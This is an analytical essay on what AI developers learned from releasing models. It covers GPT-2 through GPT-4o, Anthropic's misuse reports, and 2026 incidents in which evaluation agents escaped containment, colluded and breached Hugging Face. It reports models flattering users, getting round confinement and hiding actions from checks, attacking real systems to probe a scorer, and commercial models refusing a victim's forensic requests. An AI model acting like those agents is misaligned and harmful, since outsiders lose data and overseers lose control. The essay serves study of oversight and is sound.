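When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released larger versions in May, August and November, the last with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI hoped to learn from each version before it published a stronger one.

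In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported very little misuse of GPT-2. They watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing how to misuse the model, but those people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Other people used the model to complete code, correct grammar and write games. These findings helped persuade OpenAI to publish the two largest versions.

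Little discussion of misuse on forums is weak evidence about the most capable attackers. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-sponsored groups had the most resources and motivation to misuse the model and were also the hardest to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with it. They also expected that somebody would eventually build an easy tool for producing text in bulk, which unskilled people could misuse, but they could not predict when. Nine months of observation therefore showed little more than that the feared misuse had not come quickly.

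The safeguards came mainly from experiments. OpenAI built and published a program that recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95 per cent accuracy. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories written by the model. Readers found the best stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75 per cent of the time, which was similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. At the Middlebury Institute, researchers trained the model on extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up the ideology. These researchers needed access to the model, but OpenAI could give it to them under a legal agreement without publishing anything.

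The work on detection also shows that lessons from a weaker system may not carry over to a stronger one. A detector trained on text from the largest model worked well on text from the smaller ones, but a detector trained on a small model's text did worse on the largest model's. Researchers who had only the small public version would therefore have built a weaker detector. In May, OpenAI addressed this by publishing samples of text from all four versions, so other researchers could develop detectors using the largest model's text six months before they could download the model.

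In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation based partly on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane describes two difficulties with the plan. Many researchers thought they were well placed to study GPT-2's risks and objected that OpenAI had kept it from them. The plan also depended on other laboratories not releasing similar models. Students soon reproduced GPT-2 independently. One decided not to publish his copy, but another group released a similar model, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could no longer keep the technology from a determined person.

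A developer who releases a model in stages can cancel the next stage but cannot undo the previous one, and may also lose control of the stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, and that somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

### GPT-3: unexpected kinds of misuse

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and, from June 2020, let developers' software send requests to it through an API. The company could therefore see what people asked for and cut off anyone who broke its rules.

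OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some promoted dubious medical products through spam, and others acted out racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to foresee some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

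OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers because people had written long misleading articles in earlier influence campaigns. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short messages drawing attention to misleading material could be the greater danger. It also rewrote its policies and built programs to detect hate speech, violence and other forbidden content, then used those programs to clean the training data of later models.

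OpenAI claims that it could not have gained these insights without real-world deployment. The claim is convincing for the kinds of misuse, because the company had consulted outside experts and still given too much weight to disinformation. But most of this deployment was much more limited than a general release. GPT-3 began as a private beta for invited users, and OpenAI kept a waiting list until shortly before it wrote its report. It tested longer answers with a small number of customers.

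The minimum size of such a trial depends on how rare the misuse is and whom the company admits. If one applicant in 1,000 is a spammer, a trial with 100 randomly chosen applicants has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, while a trial with 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance. If the company admits only people it trusts, even a very large trial may find no spammers. The experience with GPT-3's early users is therefore a good argument for a monitored trial open to strangers, but a much weaker one for opening the service to everybody at once.

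The report does not give rates of misuse or estimate the harm. The people who received advertisements for dubious medicines had not joined any trial, and OpenAI's improved filters could help them only after those advertisements had reached them.

### InstructGPT: learning what people ask for

Use can also help developers find a remedy. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of a text, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues corrected this with reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. Contractors then gave feedback by ranking several answers to each prompt.

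The researchers called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking, but most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier versions on a test page called the Playground. OpenAI repeatedly notified these users that it might train models on what they typed. The researchers left out data from customers who had built the API into working products.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time (±3 points), and 71 per cent of the time when researchers added examples of the task to GPT-3's prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It did not clearly do better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

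These figures show that the whole procedure worked, but not how much the users' prompts contributed. For a better guide to that, Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78 and 79 per cent of the time. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as sorting texts into categories or answering factual questions. Such tasks made up only about 18 per cent of what API customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The records of use made it obvious that academic researchers had been preparing models for the wrong tasks.

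Even this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training on users' prompts, because InstructGPT had also learned from rankings and the other two models had not. The model from the first step, which had only imitated the contractors' answers, is a fairer baseline. Against that model, the FLAN version won about 30 per cent of comparisons and the T0 version about 27 per cent. The choice of prompts therefore still seems to matter a great deal, although OpenAI's models had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same kind of users as the training prompts.

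A closed trial could probably have supplied similar prompts, since a few thousand paid volunteers would also ask for stories, summaries and ideas. People rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions, so its public release had not produced enough suitable prompts, and contractors wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models. To measure what the users added, researchers would have to compare a model trained on users' prompts with one trained on volunteers' prompts.

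OpenAI also learned very little about harm from the prompts. At first the contractors marked answers that might be harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues stopped this because it required too much speculation about what people would do with the text. The prompts were typed into a test page, so OpenAI could see what people wanted from the model but not what happened after they got it.

### GPT-4o: a trial that measured the wrong thing

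On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company expected a fairly subtle improvement, but the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had tested the update. Automated tests covered mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users, but also examined its answers to people asking about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff held conversations with the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old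 one. These users seemed to like the new version.

None of the tests that could block the release measured sycophancy. Some staff testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval, and it now says it was wrong to release the update.

The A/B test was the kind of small trial that the formal models recommend, but it failed because it measured how much users liked the new version of GPT-4o, and people enjoy flattery. The choice of measure mattered much more than the number of users, since a test with a hundred times as many would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much they liked it.

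The same weakness may have helped cause the fault. OpenAI trained the update with a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thinks this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This closely resembles the hidden fault that Wentworth described in 2022. The model learned to please the people who rated it, and the company then relied partly on users' ratings to decide whether the model was good.

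OpenAI reacted quickly. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has not reported how many of them received the update or acted on its bad advice. Restoring the earlier version ended the exposure but could not undo any decisions users had already made.

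OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and decided that behavioural faults, such as deception or unreliability, could block a launch even when users rated the model well. It planned to give more weight to staff testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

Most of this was possible before the release. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The company had no test for sycophancy, but it could have written one without exposing the public to the faulty update.

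OpenAI also says it came to fully recognise how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. This lesson had to come from use, because no laboratory could have observed such a change in habits. But people had formed the habit with earlier versions, so the company could have learned about it from existing conversations.

### Usage analysis and threat reports at Anthropic

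Some kinds of misuse are invisible in any single conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a program of the same name that Anthropic uses to look for patterns across many conversations. An AI model summarises each conversation, and the program groups similar summaries and gives each group a title and description. Employees can then examine the groups without reading the conversations. On 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects the researchers already knew, Clio identified the right category 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

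Using Clio, Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* explains that asking for a list of keywords for a blog is innocent, and that the abuse became apparent only when many accounts did it together. A tester who made the same request before release would have seen nothing wrong and would have been right to pass the model.

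Clio is much less useful against a person acting alone, because it protects privacy by discarding any group with too few accounts. An unusual plan discussed by one user would not appear in the results. Anthropic relies on other detection tools and human investigators for such cases.

Anthropic's investigators publish the most notable cases of misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to obtain jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic programming skills who sold ransomware written by AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored the risk from each between 0 and 100. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to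 56 per cent in the second.

The evidence for that increase is weaker than it looks. Guru and colleagues chose accounts they had enough detail about, so the 832 may not represent all the accounts Anthropic banned, and are even less likely to represent those it never found. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly related to the risk score, with a correlation of 0.27, although security analysts often judge attackers by that number or by their skill. In the most serious case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. They stood out because they had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. Anthropic has since begun developing ways to detect this pattern. On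 its most capable models, it also blocks some forbidden requests immediately and checks the credentials of security professionals who need help with work that an attacker might also do.

Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It appeared on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic warns that these operations are not typical of misuse. One group, which the company links to Russian espionage, had AI agents rewrite its malicious programs whenever a security product recognised them, until the product no longer did. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from an authority in North Africa. Anthropic used what it learned from the case to strengthen its safeguards,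 but the harm from the theft fell on the people in those records.

Opponents with something to gain also keep adapting. In another case, an AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick, to copy its written reasoning and train another model on it. The company then built a larger operation around the few tricks that worked. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes stolen records less useful. A laboratory could automate 12,000 attempts without a public release, but opponents' resources are harder to imitate. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second set of accounts.

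Spies and criminals would not join a closed trial under their own names, so this episode is the strongest evidence that public use reveals who misuses a model and how they organise themselves, which other tests cannot. It provides less evidence about what a model can do. Researchers can measure that in a simulation, as AISI does, and Anthropic itself now studies the cyber abilities of its most capable model before making it widely available.

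Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. This may mean the restrictions work, but Fable 5 launched only partway through the period, and some misuse may have moved to other models. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American one because it judged their safeguards weaker.

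### OpenAI's long-running model: failures found inside the company

In 2026 OpenAI built a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods, and used it to disprove a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The company let a limited number of employees use the model under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes behavior the model then showed that none of the existing evaluations had revealed.

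Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one example, the company had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, while the general instructions for the task called for public posting. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the system that confined it and published the results on a public website. In the other, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and disguised its actions when an automated check blocked it.

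OpenAI's older safeguards judged one action at a time, but a long task may contain hundreds of actions that each look acceptable and together lead to something nobody would have approved. Evaluations built for shorter tasks also gave the model less opportunity to persist.

The company paused internal access and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, after finding that models tended to forget them.
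- It built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause the work until a person has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

Researchers then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

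The report doesn't say how many sessions employees ran, how often the model misbehaved or what share of the failures the monitor caught. The replay used situations that had already gone wrong, so a good result is stronger evidence that OpenAI had dealt with those failures than that it had dealt with ones nobody had yet seen. The model also might not attempt the same thing twice, which makes a before-and-after comparison less certain.

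OpenAI concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It does support learning from use, since a period of real work exposed behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed. But a limited group of employees was enough to find the failures, so it doesn't support wide release, in which customers would have run many more sessions before anyone had built the monitor. Better laboratory work might have found some of the failures, because the public posting happened during an internal evaluation.

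Some effects of internal use also reached outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public posting, which described a faster way to train a small language model, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest credited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The information was harmless and useful, but a dangerous discovery could have spread just as fast. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been running in a company test.

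### Where the safeguards came from

The table shows what each stage of use contributed. The column for public deployment includes private betas and other limited releases to customers.

| Episode | Laboratory experiment | Internal deployment | Public deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Text detector; studies of fake news and extremist writing | None reported | Little visible misuse, which encouraged further release |
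| GPT-3, 2020–22 | Forecasts of disinformation, which led to a limit on length | None reported | Unexpected spam and abuse; new policies and filters |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training method and contractors' rankings | None reported | Prompts from users of a test page |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Staff testers' doubts, which OpenAI overruled; later, tests for sycophancy | None reported | Discovery of sycophancy; withdrawal of the update |
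| Anthropic's usage analysis and threat reports, 2024–26 | Check of Clio on artificial conversations | None reported | Spam network and organised attacks; bans, new detection and blocking |
| Long-running model, 2026 | Public posting during an evaluation; new evaluations and replays | Failures in long tasks; pause; monitoring of whole sessions | None |

The column for internal deployment is almost empty, but this may reflect what companies chose to report as much as what they learned. They publish much less about how their own staff use a model than about a product that millions of people have seen.

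A similar bias affects the whole record. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults. Tests before release find 90, users find eight, and nobody finds the last two. A list of lessons from deployment would contain only the eight that users found, giving the impression that tests achieve little and use reveals everything. Companies also have a reason to publish cases in which they found and fixed a problem, since such cases support their way of working.

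The record of deployed systems has no comparison group, because nobody released one version of GPT-4o after the usual tests and held back a similar version for three more months of research, then counted the faults and injuries in each case. Without that comparison, an observer can see that a safeguard followed a failure but cannot tell whether release produced the safeguard sooner, or with less harm, than further research would have. The reports also do not show how much harm most of the safeguards prevented. Anthropic can count the accounts it bans, for example, but a banned user may return under another name or move to a different model.

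Choosing early users well could make a limited trial more informative. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model, and suggests that a neutral board should decide who receives early access. Such a board could give access to people the developer would not have thought of or would rather not invite. Auditors would also have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

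The strongest evidence for wide release would be a serious danger that only a large and varied public could reveal, and that the developer fixed before anyone was badly harmed. The spam network that Anthropic found comes closest. It was visible only across many accounts, and the company could stop it by banning them, but it was one of the least dangerous discoveries in the record.

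## Case reports: when experiments harm people outside the laboratory

When an experiment goes wrong, the developer learns from it and keeps the product, while outsiders may bear some of the harm without having agreed to take part. Critics of the experimentation-first approach think this is unfair, however useful the lesson is. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, argues that people who rely on the internet should not have to protect themselves at their own expense from AI companies' "unsafe experiments".

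The criticism is strongest when outsiders lose a great deal, when the developer is slow to tell them, and when the developer could have learned the same thing without putting them at risk. Developers can answer part of it by bearing most of the loss themselves, or by publishing what they learned so that others can use it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, in environments without internet access, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

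OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave.

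About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already found a way to produce the answers but believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI reports that its scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

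The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, while its staff worked around the clock. The agents had also broken into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service that Axios does not name.

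OpenAI was also a victim. The agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. But OpenAI had chosen to run the tests, and it had received signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
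| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity disables an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | Evaluations resume after repairs, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
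| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI starts to stop the evaluation and connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring system, which uses AI to pick out suspicious activity. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was still running the evaluation three days after that disclosure. The two sides in the California lawsuit disagree about how OpenAI found out, though in both accounts Hugging Face noticed first. In their complaint, the plaintiffs say OpenAI has admitted that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own security alert led it to the agents.

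Safeguards on other companies' models then hindered the investigation by the victim, Hugging Face. It tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, which it could download and run on its own computers. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack, but it does not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards. This is a small example of the harmful side effects of precautions that Kaivanto wants regulators to count.

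OpenAI quarantined the model responsible for most of the attack and paused some of its training. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also clarified its rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

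The outside investigation confirms only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that they noted every removal important to their conclusions. They concentrated on the week of the attack and did not examine OpenAI's response, so the history of missed warnings comes from OpenAI. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing something so embarrassing, but it could have left out other mistakes.

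### Other tests that reached real systems

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations went back to April, and the model Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Three months or more may therefore have passed between a breach and its disclosure. Anthropic later halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, Reuters reported.

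In another case, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites that month. No court has ruled on the allegation.

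The delay was harmful regardless of what the agents took. A government that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot repair the weakness, check whether anyone else has used it, or warn the people whose records it holds. Hugging Face had published its own discovery before OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI could hardly have kept that attack quiet once it knew who was responsible. The Australian government depended much more on OpenAI's willingness to tell it. Two cases cannot establish how developers usually behave, but they show that victims rely more on the developer's disclosure when they can't detect an intrusion themselves.

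Public evaluators can cause this kind of harm too. AISI has run tests on the live internet that reached real systems. Giving a government body responsibility for dangerous tests does not make the test environment secure, though it may remove the commercial pressure to hurry. A duty to contain experiments and notify victims would therefore have to cover AISI as well as the companies.

Meta has also said that one of its systems hacked into places it should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complains that California has singled out his company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He has a point, since California blames OpenAI's internal culture, while failures at several laboratories suggest a wider cause. But an industry-wide fault is a better argument for a common rule than for leaving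 each company to correct itself.

California's lawsuit tries to make the experimenter bear some of the consequences. It asks a court to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes, make the company surrender any profits from that conduct, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both named OpenAI organisations liable, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly influence a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, and the order to change and the surrender of profits could matter much more than the penalties.

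### Harm to users of chatbots

The agents' victims lost data, working time and some of their security. Families suing over publicly deployed chatbots allege that they lost a child, a parent or a spouse.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued in August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that, to the extent anything "caused" the death, his misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT contributed to it in whole or in part. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so the update cannot explain his death. If his parents are right, the fault already existed in the earlier version, which OpenAI considered normal.

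A judge in San Francisco agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including Raine, and stayed them until a trial judge could be assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Not all of the cases concern a death. The plaintiffs' motion, cited in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covered eight of them, and five of those were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

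Coordination organises the courts' work but does not determine fault. In November 2026, 19 months after Adam's death, Hindustan Times still described his parents' claims as allegations.

Other rulings have also been procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions that she was spying on him and trying to kill him. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge let the estate's suit continue alongside a state suit on behalf of his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

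Suzanne Adams is the clearest example of an outsider among these cases. She had not agreed to any risk from her son's use of ChatGPT, whatever he accepted when he signed up. If the allegations are true, no warning or contract term given to him could have made the risk to her voluntary.

Newer cases involve other kinds of advice. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer, allege that GPT-4o guided her off the medicine that controlled her seizures. She died in February 2026, reportedly on the 12th. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had discontinued the model, which it removed from the consumer app on 13 February, about ten months after Adam Raine's death.

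LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a later case. It reports that on 30 March 2026 the boy asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that he died 23 days later. His parents allege that the chatbot had reinforced troubling ideas about death, and that OpenAI neither alerted them nor intervened. If their account is accurate, withdrawing GPT-4o from the app did not solve the problem.

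By November, at least eight American states had sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. A lawsuit alone doesn't prove even that the alleged crime took place. In one recent case, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped the criminal charges against her for lack of evidence.

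Sacks and other advocates of experimentation rely on liability to make developers stop in time, and these cases are an early test of it. The results so far are discouraging, because companies release products much faster than courts decide cases. A lawsuit can also end without any public finding. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge let claims about the chatbot's design and missing warnings proceed, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. A settlement can compensate a family and make a company more careful, but other developers and parents learn very little from it about whether the product was at fault.

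### Limited damage, luck and missing checks

Defenders of experimentation can point out that the agent incidents did limited damage, as far as anyone knows. Hugging Face's public models stayed intact. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and its employee Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The incidents also produced knowledge that others could use, and that a society tolerating no accidents would have had to go without. OpenAI published a technical report, AISI drew on earlier incidents to assess GPT-6 Astra, and several companies paused work and strengthened their safeguards.

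This is a serious reply, but luck partly limited the damage. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of 12 July many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators could identify. Activity fell sharply, both because these runs had ended and because the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer. OpenAI did not begin to shut down the evaluation until a week later. The agents also happened to choose a victim with an able security team and its own AI tools, which a small hospital would not have had.

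Luck was only part of the explanation. Some agents refused to join because they considered the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data, so the models' training had left some restraint in place. But of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues counted as active on the message board during the main period of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

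A limited number of accidents without serious harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Suppose that 80 such incidents caused no serious harm, and that each independently carried the same risk of causing it. If that risk were 3.7 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that all 80 passed without serious harm, and a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the next 80 would cause it. The real risk might be far lower, but 80 harmless incidents cannot rule out a risk that few people would accept. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

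Several of the failures lay in containment, and OpenAI could have found them by checking its own arrangements before the test:

- **Monitoring.** OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in much of its training and in most of its staff's coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, but even a much poorer monitor would have had a chance of catching something.
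- **Impossible tasks.** None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The company's past results could have told it where agents were likely to get stuck.
- **Earlier warnings.** Staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the incident of 5 July did not understand the significance of this. A rule for passing on such reports would have required no new research.

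OpenAI had also left out the instructions and controls that surround its models in ChatGPT. In later experiments, the ordinary ChatGPT set-up reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had a good reason to leave these safeguards out, since a test of what a model can do at its worst may need weaker ones, and AISI switches them off too. But a laboratory that removes a model's safeguards needs stronger containment, and OpenAI ran these tests without even the monitoring it used elsewhere.

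The agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about, so no checklist would have found them all. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). This is a reason to be more selective about which experiments to run, because a developer that cannot guarantee containment exposes outsiders to risk each time it tests a dangerous ability.

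OpenAI learned something new about agents when those with different tasks formed a collective, divided up the work and talked one another out of their doubts. But it could have learned this from agents communicating inside a properly closed system, and its staff had seen the first signs in May. The damage at Hugging Face added little to that knowledge but made people act on it. OpenAI reorganised its safeguards after an outsider suffered harm, and the attack helped convince Amodei that a slowdown was necessary. This evidence is uncomfortable for the experimentation-first side because it suggests that a laboratory may have the information it needs and still not correct itself until someone else is harmed.

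### What incident counts can show

NPR reports that the figure of more than 80 losses of control is higher than the numbers OpenAI had made public and outside researchers had found. It shows that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated failure, but it does not mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 cyberattacks. International Business Times UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks. California complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the cases, so outsiders cannot tell how many were trivial.

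Calculating an incident rate requires a count of uses as well as a count of incidents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July evaluation alone. Eighty losses of control in 100,000 runs would be one in 1,250, while 80 in 100 million would be fewer than one in a million. The first rate would be alarming for models with strong cyber abilities. The second might be tolerable if the incidents were minor, but not if one could disable a power grid.

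An incident count also doesn't show how many agents misbehaved. The attack on Hugging Face counts as one incident, although about 700 agents took part. A company could report fewer incidents in a year when more of its agents misbehaved, if they acted together.

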